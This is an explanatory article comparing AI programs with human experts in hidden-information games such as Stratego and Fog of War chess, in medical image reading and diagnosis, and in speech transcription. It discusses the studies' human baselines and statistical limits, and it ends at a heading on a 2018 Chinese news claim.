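A player in two-player hold'em has one of 1,326 possible hands, so a program can consider all of them. In Stratego, each player arranges 40 pieces on a board, in one of over 10³³ possible arrangements, and tries to capture the opponent's flag. A piece's rank stays hidden from the opponent until it meets an enemy piece in battle. The table gives the main results in Stratego and two other games with hidden positions, counting draws as half a win.

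| Game | Program and year of match | Human opponent | Games | Program's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stratego | DeepNash, 2022 | Top players on the Gravon website | 50 | 84% |
| Stratego | Ataraxos, 2025 | Pim Niemeijer, four-time world champion | 20 | 85% |
| Fog of War chess | Obscuro, 2024 | Top-ranked player on chess.com | 20 | 80% |
| Generals.io | "Average Joe", 2026 | Mithraaaa, one of the two highest-rated players | 256 | 74% |
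| Generals.io | "Average Joe", 2026 | shimatetsu, the other highest-rated player | 50 | 64% |

DeepMind's DeepNash learned by self-play, with a training method that steered it toward equilibrium, and did not search during games. *Mastering Stratego, the classic game of imperfect information* (Perolat, De Vylder and colleagues, 2022) describes a game in which it bluffed by chasing a strong piece with a weak one. The human opponent took the weak piece for the highest-ranking one, tried to ambush it with a spy, and lost the spy. In another game, DeepNash gave up two valuable pieces but learned where the opponent's strongest ones were. Its network estimated a 70% chance of winning despite the losses, and it won.

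DeepNash's results placed it among the top three players in Gravon's history, but they did not show that it could beat the best player. In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) judge that the top humans remained ahead until the paper's own program, Ataraxos, played Niemeijer, the most successful player in the game's history. The two programs' scores are almost identical, but DeepNash played a range of strong opponents, while Ataraxos played Niemeijer.

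Ataraxos also began with self-play. In hidden-information games, this can make a learner cycle through the same strategies, as when two rock-paper-scissors players keep switching to beat each other's last choice. Sokota and colleagues prevented this by penalizing the program for becoming too predictable. They started with a strong penalty and large updates, then reduced both as training went on.

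They also trained a second network to predict the opponent's hidden pieces. Before each move, Ataraxos uses it to generate many plausible arrangements, plays out each candidate move against them, and estimates the move's average result. It then shifts its probabilities toward the better moves and picks one at random according to the new probabilities, so its play remains hard to predict. In the match, this took about 1.3 seconds per move.

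Ataraxos won 15 games, lost one and drew four. If the 16 games with a winner had been coin flips, Ataraxos would have had about a 0.00026 chance of winning at least 15. The games weren't really independent, but the arrangement favored Niemeijer, who had three weeks to study a program that would not adapt. He also received $100 for each win and $50 for each draw. Ataraxos later won 38 of 40 games against visitors to the 2025 world championship. Even so, 20 games against a champion test for weaknesses less thoroughly than the computer-trained attacks that exposed KataGo's blind spot in Go.

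Training Ataraxos cost a few thousand dollars. It used about 1/500 of DeepNash's computing budget and 1/30 as many self-play games. Because it needed fewer games, part of the saving must come from better methods and not just cheaper hardware. A version for Barrage Stratego, which has eight pieces per side, beat three of the game's four top-ranked players. Versions for the card games Hanabi and *dou dizhu* also did well, but Sokota and colleagues compared them only with other programs, so those results don't show that AI has surpassed people.

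The methods used for poker require a program to consider every situation that could matter to what each player thinks the other knows. In two-player hold'em, that means at most about 1.6 million combinations of cards. In Fog of War chess, where players see only their own pieces and the squares those pieces can move to, it can mean 10¹⁸ positions, by the calculation in *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2025).

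The program Obscuro keeps a list of all the positions consistent with what it has seen, usually no more than a million, and samples a few hundred of them. It ignores positions that matter only through long chains of "I think that you think that I think". It then builds a tree of possible continuations, computes an approximate equilibrium for the tree with a version of CFR, and extends the tree where play is likely to go. Stockfish, a program for ordinary chess, scores the positions at the ends of the branches.

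Obscuro runs on consumer hardware. It won 97 of 100 completed games against players of varying strength before beating the top-ranked player 16–4. Two equally strong players would produce a result at least that lopsided about 1.2% of the time. Each side had three minutes plus two seconds per move. This is the usual pace for the game, but the match doesn't show how well a person could play with an hour to think.

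The experiments also showed that a program needs enough randomness to avoid being predictable, but plays worse if it gives too much weight to inferior moves. Obscuro never randomizes among more than three moves, and often doesn't randomize at all. Zhang and Sandholm had it play 1,000 games against a version without these limits, and the standard version scored 70%.

### Were the real-time matches fair?

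Real-time strategy games also hide much of the map, but players act at the same time and under time pressure. A program could therefore win by clicking faster or seeing more of the screen at once, even with a worse strategy.

In StarCraft II, a war game, players control many units and view the map through a movable camera. DeepMind's AlphaStar beat two professionals 5–0 each in matches announced in January 2019, but it had the advantage of seeing every visible part of the map at once. One of the professionals then beat a version that had to use a camera. For later tests, DeepMind required a camera view and capped AlphaStar at 22 actions in any five seconds. Under these limits, it reached an expert but not superhuman level, ranking above 99.8% of rated players.

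In Dota 2, two teams of five fight over a shared map. The program OpenAI Five beat the reigning world champions 2–0 in April 2019. OpenAI gave it a reaction time of about a fifth of a second, similar to a person's. But it had an advantage because it received data on every visible unit directly from the game, without having to read a screen or move a camera. The match also allowed only 17 of the game's more than 100 characters, so OpenAI Five was superhuman at a restricted version of Dota 2.

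Generals.io allows a fairer comparison because it limits both sides to one action every half second. Players expand across a grid, build armies and try to capture the opponent's base. They can see only their own territory and the squares next to it, though a scoreboard shows each side's total land and army. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained a program for seven days on four graphics processors and entered it on the game's public ladder under two account names.

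Over two months, the program won 946 of 1,147 rated games and finished first in all ten weekly standings. It won 70% of its games against the strongest group of human players. Its lead over Mithraaaa, whom the game's community regards as the best player ever, is far too large to be luck. Its result against shimatetsu is less certain (p = 0.032). The program still has advantages unrelated to strategy. It can act at every opportunity without getting tired, and it receives an exact record of the opponent's scoreboard totals over the last 512 turns, which a person would have to remember.

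The program seems to use this information to work out where the enemy base is. Straka and colleagues found a part of the network that often focuses on the right area before the base is visible. After the two sides had met, it focused on the correct block of nine squares 32% of the time, compared with 1.6% for random guessing.

The training method was also simpler than those used for poker. The program played only its current self and received a reward only for winning or losing, without computing counterfactual regrets. The Generals.io result is evidence that algorithms based on game theory don't clearly beat such general-purpose learning, at least in hidden-information games that a computer can simulate quickly. Straka and colleagues' simulator could run over 40 million turns per second on a single graphics processor. Researchers had long assumed that the game-theory algorithms would be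 clearly better at hidden-information games, as MIT's *In game theory, generalists sometimes win out over specialists* explains.

### Bridge and Diplomacy

Bridge is a card game for two partnerships. Before play begins, the players bid on how many rounds, or tricks, their side will try to win. Players also use bids to tell their partners something about their cards, so a good bidder must understand a shared code and judge how others will interpret each bid.

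In March 2022, a program from the French company NukkAI outscored bridge champions in a much narrower test than headlines about its victory suggested. Vanian (2022) reports in *Artificial intelligence keeps beating humans at games* that the organizers left out bidding, and that the program and the champions played similar deals against computer opponents, never against each other. Brown, who had no part in the project, objected that bidding is the hardest part of bridge and that adaptable people are much harder to play with than a fixed program. Both objections are sound, so the test showed only that the program was better at playing out the cards against those particular opponents, not who was better at bridge as a whole.

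Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for control of Europe. They negotiate in private, then reveal their moves at the same time, and nothing forces them to keep their promises. *AI Finds A Way* mentions programs that play variants of the game at a superhuman level. Researchers have often studied a version without negotiation.

Self-play is less useful when players can talk. A program trained only with copies of itself may develop conventions that human allies don't share, and moves that need an ally's help will fail if the ally doesn't understand them. Meta's Cicero, from 2022, therefore learned from human games and messages as well as from self-play. In 40 online games with full negotiation, it scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game. Most of its opponents weren't champions, so this is evidence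 of expert play but not of superhuman play.

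## Does AI read medical images and diagnose better than doctors?

Specialized programs now match or beat most doctors at reading some kinds of medical images. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, radiologists found more breast cancers with AI support than without it. General-purpose models such as GPT and Gemini have improved quickly at reading hard scans but still score below specialists. AI systems built from such models have beaten generalist physicians by wide margins at diagnosing difficult written cases. Most of these results come from stored images or simulated cases, which are easier to score than the care of real patients.

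### How a reader study works

In a reader study, doctors and a program judge the same images. Researchers compare the answers with a reference standard, the best available evidence of who had the disease. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom a reader flags. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom the reader clears.

Suppose 10,000 people attend screening, 60 of them have the disease, and a program has a sensitivity and a specificity of 90%. It flags 54 of the 60, along with 994 of the 9,940 healthy people, so about 5% of its 1,048 alarms are real. If specificity were 98.5%, false alarms would fall to about 149, and more than a quarter of all alarms would be real. Overall accuracy doesn't reveal this problem, because a reader who cleared everybody would be right 99.4% of the time without finding any disease.

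Most programs give each image a score, and their users choose the threshold above which an image counts as suspicious. A lower threshold raises sensitivity and lowers specificity. Researchers therefore often report the area under the curve (AUC), which summarizes performance across all thresholds. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A doctor who answers yes or no has only one sensitivity and one specificity, so the fairest comparison is to set the program to the doctor's specificity and see which of them finds more disease.

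The reference standard can bias the result. A biopsy, a laboratory examination of tissue, is usually strong evidence, but doctors don't take tissue from people who look healthy. Researchers may instead wait to see who falls ill, or pool the opinions of several experts. Pooling favors a program that has learned to imitate the group. If three doctors each judge 90% of images correctly and their mistakes are independent, their majority vote is right 97.2% of the time. A program that always agreed with the majority would outscore each of the three but repeat every mistake the majority made.

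### From eye photographs to abdominal scans

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the back of the eye caused by high blood sugar, and doctors diagnose it from photographs. Johnson's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* compiles results for programs going back to 1996 and for 14 ophthalmologists. Their diagnoses were usually compared with the pooled opinion of experts.

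| Reader | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| First program, 1996 | 88.4% | 83.5% |
| Program from 2007 | 86% | 77% |
| Program from 2013 | 97% | 59% |
| Program from 2016 | 94% | 72% |
| Google's program, late 2016 | 97.5% | 93.4% |
| Average of 14 ophthalmologists | 82% | 95% |

The researchers used different sets of photographs and didn't all look for the same degree of disease, so small differences between the rows mean little. Even the first program was more sensitive than the average ophthalmologist, but the early programs raised too many false alarms. Among 1,000 patients of whom 100 had the disease, the 2013 program would have raised about 365 false alarms, Google's program about 59, and the average ophthalmologist 45.

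Google's study, which became the model for later reader studies, found the program on par with eight ophthalmologists. At the setting in the table, the program found more disease than the 14-doctor average but was slightly less specific, so the result is better evidence that it matched experts than that it surpassed them. Johnson estimates that reaching expert level took around ten years, although the first and last programs in the table are 20 years apart.

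A CT scan of the abdomen contains hundreds of cross-sections, with many organs packed close together, and the radiologist has to check all of them, whereas the eye program looked for one disease in a single photograph. In September 2026, Alibaba's DAMO Academy and a hospital of Zhejiang University published DAMO RADAR, a program that looks for 146 conditions in 18 organs. Its reader study included 26 radiologists from 14 institutions and scans from 300 patients, according to *首个专家级通用医疗影像AI登上《科学》*, an article on the Chinese news site 澎湃新闻 (2026). RADAR's average performance was better than that of all 15 junior radiologists and eight of the 11 senior ones. The other three senior radiologists did slightly better.

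Older programs needed doctors to mark the diseased areas on thousands of scans, and each disease needed its own program, which took about two years to build. RADAR instead learned from written reports hospitals already had. It first picks out each organ, then links that part of the scan to the report's description of the organ. Earlier attempts matched whole scans to whole reports, which made the few abnormal areas hard to pick out from the normal tissue. The developers got the idea of going organ by organ from watching radiologists work, according to 新智元's *Hinton错了！中国AI登顶Science，全球首个专家级通用影像AI来了* (2026).

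A program that does well at the hospital that supplied its training data can do badly elsewhere, because scanners, patients and reporting habits differ. The developers checked for this in several ways.

| Test of RADAR | Conditions | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 39,160 scans from the developers' own test | 146 | 0.913 on average |
| Scans from eight outside medical centers | 68 to 136, depending on the center | About 0.895 on average |
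| 27,267 emergency scans | 17 | 0.904 on average |
| Two groups of patients with laboratory-confirmed results | 4 cancers | 0.891 to 0.984 |

The drop at outside centers was small, which is a good sign, though each center covered a different set of conditions. The laboratory-confirmed cases matter most for the comparison with doctors, because a program trained on radiologists' reports may learn to miss what radiologists miss, and only a standard that doesn't depend on their readings can reveal this.

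The study still gave the doctors less information than they would normally have. In a hospital, a radiologist may know about the patient's symptoms, medical history and blood tests, and 澎湃新闻 notes that diagnosis usually draws on all of these. A reader study without this information measures how well people and programs interpret images, and it probably understates how well doctors diagnose.

Some programs look for cancers in scans where radiologists normally don't. Pancreatic cancer is almost invisible on a CT scan taken without contrast dye, but in a retrospective check of such scans from 20,530 people, DAMO's program PANDA found 31 lesions that doctors had missed, or about one per 660 people. A similar program for bowel cancer, COCA, found five missed cases among 27,433 people. The patients had the scans for other reasons, so the check requires no extra scan. Nobody trains for this task,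 so there is no sensible human baseline, but these are among the clearest cases of AI detecting something in an image that experts can't.

### The Swedish trial of breast screening

Reader studies use stored images, and the answers don't affect anyone's treatment. A randomized trial is stronger evidence because it assigns patients to care with or without the program and tracks their outcomes. The largest such trial of AI in medical imaging is Sweden's MASAI. In early 2026 it was the only randomized trial of AI-supported mammography (breast X-ray screening) with reported results, according to AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*.

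Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers in the MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, which is the normal practice in Sweden. In the other group, a program first estimated the risk of cancer, and its estimate determined whether one or two radiologists would read the images. The program also marked suspicious areas. Radiologists read every mammogram in both groups, so the trial can't show whether the program alone would do better than a radiologist.

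The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, cancers that screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years. Interval cancers are a good test because they don't depend on anyone's opinion of an image. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results. The two rows on numbers of cancers follow from the published rates and from the group sizes in The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

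| Outcome | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | About 338 | About 262 |
| Interval cancers | About 82 | About 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Screening with AI found 29% more cancers without a loss of specificity and cut radiologists' readings by 44%, according to earlier analyses of the trial reported in ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026). A health service that is short of radiologists could justify using the program for the reduction in readings alone.

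The evidence on interval cancers is weaker than some coverage suggests. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* describes a 12% reduction in later diagnoses. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18, so the data are compatible with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise, including no change. Before the trial, the researchers had decided to call the new method "non-inferior" if they could rule out an increase of 20% or more, and the result narrowly met that standard.

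Screening with AI found about 76 more cancers, but the AI group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the additional cancers would probably have been found at the next screening, and finding them earlier may or may not have helped the patient. Others might never have caused symptoms. Finding harmless cancers still raises sensitivity, which is calculated here as the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those and the interval cancers. Harmless cancers seem less likely to explain the gain, though, because it appeared for invasive cancers and not for in-situ cancers, which haven't spread into surrounding tissue and are more likely to be harmless. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 versus 89) and fewer large ones (38 versus 48), but Gommers and colleagues present these counts as descriptive.

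AI support may also change how well doctors work without it. In the RADAR reader study, the program's prompts raised radiologists' sensitivity by about 10% and cut their reading time by 30.7%. Xiao Wenbo, who heads radiology at the Zhejiang hospital, told 新智元 that junior doctors write reports close to a senior doctor's standard with the program, then return to a junior level without it. Xiao wants doctors to read each scan before consulting the program.

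There is some evidence that doctors become worse at finding growths on their own after AI is introduced in colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. In one study, experienced doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of procedures before their clinics introduced it and 22.4% afterwards. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) explain in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* why this finding is disputed. The study followed only 19 doctors, the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, and the detection of advanced growths didn't fall significantly. Settling the question would take a randomized study.

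### General-purpose models on hard scans

RADAR and the program in the Swedish trial only read scans. Chatbots can also interpret images, and patients and trainee doctors already send them scans. In *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025), Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues at Ashoka University in India describe a difficult test they built for chatbots.

Radiologists from several institutions contributed cases, and two specialists chose 50 with a single clear diagnosis that a reader could make from the image alone. The set had 24 CT scans, 13 MRI scans and 13 X-rays. Four board-certified radiologists, four trainees and five AI models each gave one diagnosis per case. Graders who didn't know whose answer they were reading awarded one point for an exact match and half a point for a partly correct answer. In November 2025 the team gave the same cases to a newer model and published the results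 in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*.

| Reader | Score |
|---|---|
| Board-certified radiologists | 83% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro, set to think at length (average of three runs) | 57% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro, web version | 51% |
| Radiology trainees | 45% |
| GPT-5 | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29% |
| OpenAI o3 | 23% |
| Grok-4 | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1% |

The best AI score nearly doubled within about three months. In one case, Gemini 3.0 Pro correctly diagnosed an inflamed appendix. GPT-5 had failed to locate the appendix, alternated between two other bowel conditions, and wrongly diagnosed one of them. Gemini found the appendix, described it as widened and filled with fluid, noted changes in the surrounding fat, and ruled out five similar conditions.

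It is less certain that Gemini outscored the trainees. The original paper also breaks the scores down by type of scan, giving the trainees 57% on CT, 58% on MRI and 53% on X-rays, which can't average to 45%. Weighted by the number of cases, these scores average about 56%, which is higher than Gemini's web score and level with its best one. The models' scores don't have this inconsistency, and the radiologists' figures differ by only a few points, so the large gap between specialists and AI in 2025 is not in doubt.

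These 50 cases also differ from a radiologist's ordinary work. The team picked them because they separate experts from novices, and each reader saw selected images instead of searching through a full scan. Gemini 3 Pro scored 85.3% on a more conventional test, the Japanese radiology board exam, compared with 65% to 83% for newly certified radiologists, according to a summary by the software vendor OwnYourAI. So the same model can look better or worse than specialists depending on how hard the cases are.

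The team's second version, RadLE 2.0, has 200 cases and also tests how well a reader's confidence matches its accuracy. Readers rate their confidence from 0 to 4 or answer "I don't know". A confident correct answer earns full points, a confident wrong one loses the same number, and "I don't know" scores zero. Answering at full confidence therefore improves the expected score only if the reader is right more than half the time. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* reports that a panel of radiologists scored 988.7 of a possible 2,000 points, while the best of 16 models, Claude Fable 5, scored 758.

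Gemini 3 Pro got more diagnoses right than any other model and came close to the radiologists' accuracy. But it and several other models lost points for confident wrong answers. The CRASH Lab, which runs the test, found that several would have ranked much higher if they had declined to answer more often. Models trained specifically for medicine did even worse because they attempted nearly every case. This matters in practice because a hospital could let a program handle the cases where its confidence is high and pass the rest to a person, but only if that confidence reliably indicates whether the diagnosis is right.

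AI models also struggle when a patient has more than one thing wrong. Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026), in *ClinEdge*, gave seven leading models 32 real cases, each with a feature known to mislead a reader who relies on familiar patterns. Expert graders found that the models stopped reading an image at the first abnormality. The cases were chosen to expose such errors, so they don't show how common the errors are. Radiologists are prone to the same mistake, and according to 新智元, they fear finding one lesion among hundreds of images and missing another.

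### Diagnosis from written cases

Besides interpreting scans, a doctor making a diagnosis has to decide what to ask, which tests to order and when to stop. Microsoft built SDBench to test these decisions and the Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO) to make them. MAI-DxO coordinates several AI agents that question a simulated patient, order tests and debate the possible diagnoses. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) announced the latest results alongside a paper in *Science*.

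The test has one part with 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and another with more typical cases from an emergency department. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives the scores.

| Cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians with textbooks and online references | Physicians without references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very hard journal cases | 83% | 36% | 22% |

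On the emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%. A version designed to save money got 81% of the hard cases right, at less than half the estimated cost of the systems Microsoft compared it with.

An earlier version had drawn criticism for its human baseline. In June 2025, King and Nori's *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* reported that MAI-DxO solved up to 85% of the journal cases, while 21 experienced physicians averaged 20%. Margondai and colleagues point out that these physicians were generalists who couldn't use search engines or consult colleagues. In the 2026 study, physicians' scores rose from 22% to 36% when they had reference materials, and the system's advantage fell to a factor of about 2.3. That lead is still very large, and better access to information is unlikely to account for it.

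The choice of physicians is a more serious limitation. Generalists would normally refer patients like these to a specialist or a team of them, and no specialists took part, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 notes in *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026). The journal also selects unusual cases, so a system that suspects rare diseases too readily could do well on them but badly in a clinic, where most patients have something common. The system's lead on the emergency cases partly answers this objection, though it was smaller, at a factor of 1.7.

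Much of the improvement came from the underlying models. Microsoft tested MAI-DxO with models from several companies and got the best results with OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The arrangement of agents added to what the models could already do, so a later model might match these scores with a simpler arrangement.

A simulated case is also simpler than a patient. Someone has already decided which facts belong in the record, the answer is known, and the simulation gives clear replies to questions. Real patients forget things, describe their symptoms badly and sometimes recover before anyone finds out what was wrong. A wrong test has no consequences for a simulated patient. The benchmark can measure whether a system reaches the right diagnosis, but not whether using it would make patients healthier.

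A study published in 2026 came closer to real practice by using the records of 76 actual emergency patients. An OpenAI model that read the patients' notes gave a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of cases, compared with 55% for physicians, according to Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026). The difference is about nine patients. The physicians also worked from text, so they couldn't examine anyone.

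The same study included five other experiments, and the scoring of some may have favored the model. allenlimd argues in *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks* that the model wrote much longer answers than the physicians, and that a long list of possibilities earns more points on a scoring checklist than a short, focused answer, even if the reasoning behind it is worse. The model's advantage was small or absent where the scoring rewarded focused judgment. It was not significantly better at naming the diagnoses that a doctor must not miss, or on the one set of cases that had never been public. The result on the unpublished cases raises the possibility that the model had seen some of the other cases in training. But the difference on the unpublished cases could still be real, since the comparison with physicians using conventional resources was close to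 significance (p = 0.055).

Results from hospital inpatients suggest a smaller gap between AI and doctors. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) compared ten models' diagnoses with those made on the ward. On the 195 cases for which every model returned an answer, the models' diagnoses and the ward's had similar scores. The models also relied on radiologists, whose reports they received along with the images. Most did significantly worse when those reports were less detailed. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score, for example, fell from 3.28 to 2.90.

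A model that diagnoses well on its own doesn't always improve a doctor's diagnoses. In randomized trials with GPT-4, physicians who could use the model did no better at diagnostic reasoning than those with conventional resources. GPT-4 is far weaker than current models, so the result may not hold today. Microsoft plans to test MAI-DxO at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston but has not given a start date. Patients will talk to the system, and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent assessments.

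## Does AI transcribe and translate better than trained people?

Speech recognition programs now make fewer errors than people on clear English speech, and in a 2026 experiment the best ones also beat ordinary listeners in loud noise. People still seem to do better when voices overlap, or when they are listening to someone they know whose speech is severely impaired. In the main translation evaluation of 2025, at least one program beat the professional human translation in nine of the 15 language pairs that allowed a comparison. In both fields, researchers announced that programs had matched humans on a narrow test years before programs could handle a wide range of speakers, languages and recording conditions.

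### Counting errors in a transcript

The standard measure of a transcript is its word error rate:

(substitutions + deletions + insertions) / number of words spoken

Suppose someone says the ten-word sentence "The nurse moved the two old beds into the hall", and a program transcribes it as "The nurse moved two cold beds right into the hall." The program deleted one "the", substituted "cold" for "old", and inserted "right". Three errors in ten words is a word error rate of 30%.

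Word error rate weights every error equally, so omitting "the" counts as much as writing "cold beds" for "old beds". The rate can also exceed 100%, because a program can insert any number of words that nobody said. When someone reads a book aloud, researchers can check the transcript against the book. For a conversation, they have to check it against another person's transcript, which may not be correct either, so some "errors" are disagreements about a mumbled word.

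### Microsoft, IBM and the Switchboard calls

Switchboard is a collection of recorded telephone calls, begun in the 1990s, in which strangers discuss an assigned topic. It became the best-known test of conversational speech recognition. According to *The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (2015), the University of Cambridge reached an error rate of 19.3% in 2000, and IBM reached 15.2% in 2004 and 8.0% in 2015. Researchers usually put the human error rate at about 4%.

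In October 2016 a Microsoft team announced that its program had reached human parity in transcribing conversation. The team had tried to trace the 4% figure for human error and found only a "personal communication", so it measured professional transcribers on the test recordings (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016, *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*). These included a second set of calls, CallHome, in which friends and relatives talk about whatever they like. IBM doubted the result and published its own measurement five months later (Saon, Kurata and colleagues, 2017, *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines*).

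| Word error rate | Switchboard | CallHome |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's transcribers | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| Microsoft's program, 2016 | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| IBM's best transcriber, after checking | 5.1% | 6.8% |
| IBM's other two transcribers, after checking | 5.2% and 5.6% | 7.6% and 7.8% |
| IBM's program, 2017 | 5.5% | 10.3% |

The two companies used the same recordings but gave people different tasks. Microsoft sent dozens of hours of audio to a transcription company every week, and one week it included the test calls without identifying them. As usual, one person transcribed each call and a second corrected the transcript. The transcribers heard short segments from one side of the conversation, as the program did.

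IBM's supplier chose three transcribers for the quality of their past work. They listened to the audio three or four times and spent 12 to 14 minutes on each minute of speech. A senior colleague then checked each transcript, and IBM used the best of the three as its human baseline. The transcribers knew about the experiment, as *Arabic Speech Recognition by End-to-End, Modular Systems and Human* (2021) points out. On CallHome, Saon and colleagues traced most of the difference from Microsoft's human baseline to missing words, because IBM's best transcriber left out far fewer than Microsoft's.

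Microsoft measured professionals on an ordinary working day, while IBM measured something closer to the best people can do. Microsoft's claim of expert parity was reasonable for Switchboard, although its lead of 0.1 percentage points was only about 21 words out of 21,400. IBM's program also made slightly fewer errors on Switchboard than the weakest of the three transcribers whose work IBM had checked. The claim was much weaker for CallHome, where all three of IBM's transcribers made far fewer errors than either program, even before the senior colleague corrected their work.

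Switchboard scores also overstated the programs' ability. Saon and colleagues noted that 36 of the 40 speakers in the test also appeared in the training recordings, some in as many as eight other conversations, and that their program was very good at memorizing speech patterns. The programs had less of an advantage on CallHome, since nearly all the training data consisted of calls between strangers. In August 2017 Microsoft announced an error rate of 5.1% on Switchboard, level with IBM's best transcriber, but by then a Switchboard score was a poor guide to how well a program would transcribe an unfamiliar voice.

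### Clean speech and noisy speech

Programs had caught up with people on read speech a little earlier. In 2015 the Chinese company Baidu compared its program Deep Speech 2 with online workers at transcribing audiobook recordings. The workers got 5.83% of words wrong and the program 5.33%, according to *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* (2025). Recent programs have an error rate of about 1.7% on clean audiobook recordings.

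The programs' accuracy differs much more on noisy recordings. *Too Good to Be True* (de Oliveira, Peer and Gerkmann, 2026) compared how well 20 people and seven programs transcribed the same recordings of English sentences. The noise ranged from slightly louder than the voice to much quieter. The people could pause and replay the audio, but they weren't professional transcribers. The table gives word accuracy (100% minus the word error rate) for the people and four of the programs. The last column shows accuracy after noise-removal software had processed the noisy recordings. It uses the noise-removal program that lowered people's accuracy least, out of five in the study.

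| Listener | Clean | Noisy | Noise removed by software |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 people | 95.1% | 85.6% | 81.2% |
| Whisper Large v3 Turbo | 98.1% | 94.1% | 91.4% |
| Parakeet TDT v2 | 97.0% | 95.0% | 89.8% |
| wav2vec2 | 96.1% | 70.2% | 81.1% |
| QuartzNet | 94.6% | 58.2% | 71.2% |

QuartzNet and wav2vec2, which date from around 2020, transcribed clean speech about as accurately as people but fell far behind them in noise. Whisper and Parakeet, which were trained on much larger and noisier collections of speech, beat human listeners in noise by about nine percentage points. Noise-removal software made the results worse for people and for the two best programs, probably because it damaged the speech while removing the noise.

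The averages don't show that Whisper sometimes repeats a phrase over and over. In the worst case that de Oliveira and colleagues found, a Whisper model made more than 21 errors for every word spoken. They counted such transcripts as 0% accurate, since a few of them would otherwise have dominated the average. A person who can't make out a word leaves a gap, which is much easier for a reader to notice than invented text.

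*Moravec's Paradox* (2025) reports nearly the opposite result for speech in noise. People understood 80% of the key words when the noise was as loud as the speech, while a modern speech recognition program had error rates above 80% in heavy noise. But that study had only nine volunteers and took some of its human figures from earlier research. De Oliveira and colleagues gave people and programs the same recordings, so their result deserves more weight. The type of noise may also explain part of the conflict.

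The evidence suggests that people do better than AI with overlapping voices. In the same 2025 study, listeners who had to follow one voice among several repeated its sentence correctly 92% of the time on average. The program often mixed pieces of two speakers' sentences or produced gibberish. The voices in the human test seemed to come from different places, which makes them easier to tell apart, and it isn't clear whether the program could use this cue.

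People also did better on damaged radio signals. *Conducting Mission-Critical Voice Experiments with Automated Speech Recognition and Crowdsourcing* (2025) tested the kind of speech that emergency services send by radio. People beat Google's speech recognition service at every level of damage, and their lead grew as the bursts of corrupted data got longer. Google's service was the weakest program in the study, though, so people's lead over the best program was probably smaller.

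### Which speakers do programs understand?

In 2020 Allison Koenecke and colleagues at Stanford University tested speech recognition programs from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with Black and white Americans. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. The gap was just as large for identical phrases spoken by members of both groups, so grammar or vocabulary could not explain it. The programs had trouble with the sounds themselves, most likely because their training data contained too little speech from Black Americans. Even the error rate for white speakers was more than three times what Microsoft and IBM had reported for Switchboard three years earlier.

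Programs have improved a lot since then, but they are still uneven. In *Talking to Robots*, Pekarek Rosin, Gachot and colleagues (2025) ran four leading programs on eight collections of recordings, which included accented, spontaneous and impaired speech and speakers of different ages. The programs had similar scores on standard benchmarks, but their performance on these recordings varied widely, as did their tendency to invent text. The study compared the programs only with each other, so it doesn't show whether a trained transcriber would have done better with the same speakers.

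One small experiment compared a program with people who knew the speaker. *Personalized Automatic Speech Recognition for a Dysarthric and Tracheostomic Speaker* (2026) describes a program built for a single Czech speaker with poor control of the speech muscles and a surgical opening in the windpipe. The experiment used the character error rate, which counts errors in letters instead of words. Eight strangers averaged 118%, which means they understood essentially nothing, and four of the speaker's assistants averaged 71%. The best assistant got 42%, significantly better than the program. That assistant was used to listening to the speaker without seeing them and already knew much of what they were likely to say. A program could in principle learn the same things, but it would need far more recordings of one person than usually exist.

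Less common languages have a similar shortage of data. In November 2025 Meta released programs that transcribe more than 1,600 languages and reported character error rates below 10% for 78% of them. This greatly expands coverage, but it doesn't show that the programs match people, because a character error rate of 10% can mean that a third or more of the words contain a mistake.

### The 2018 claim about Chinese news

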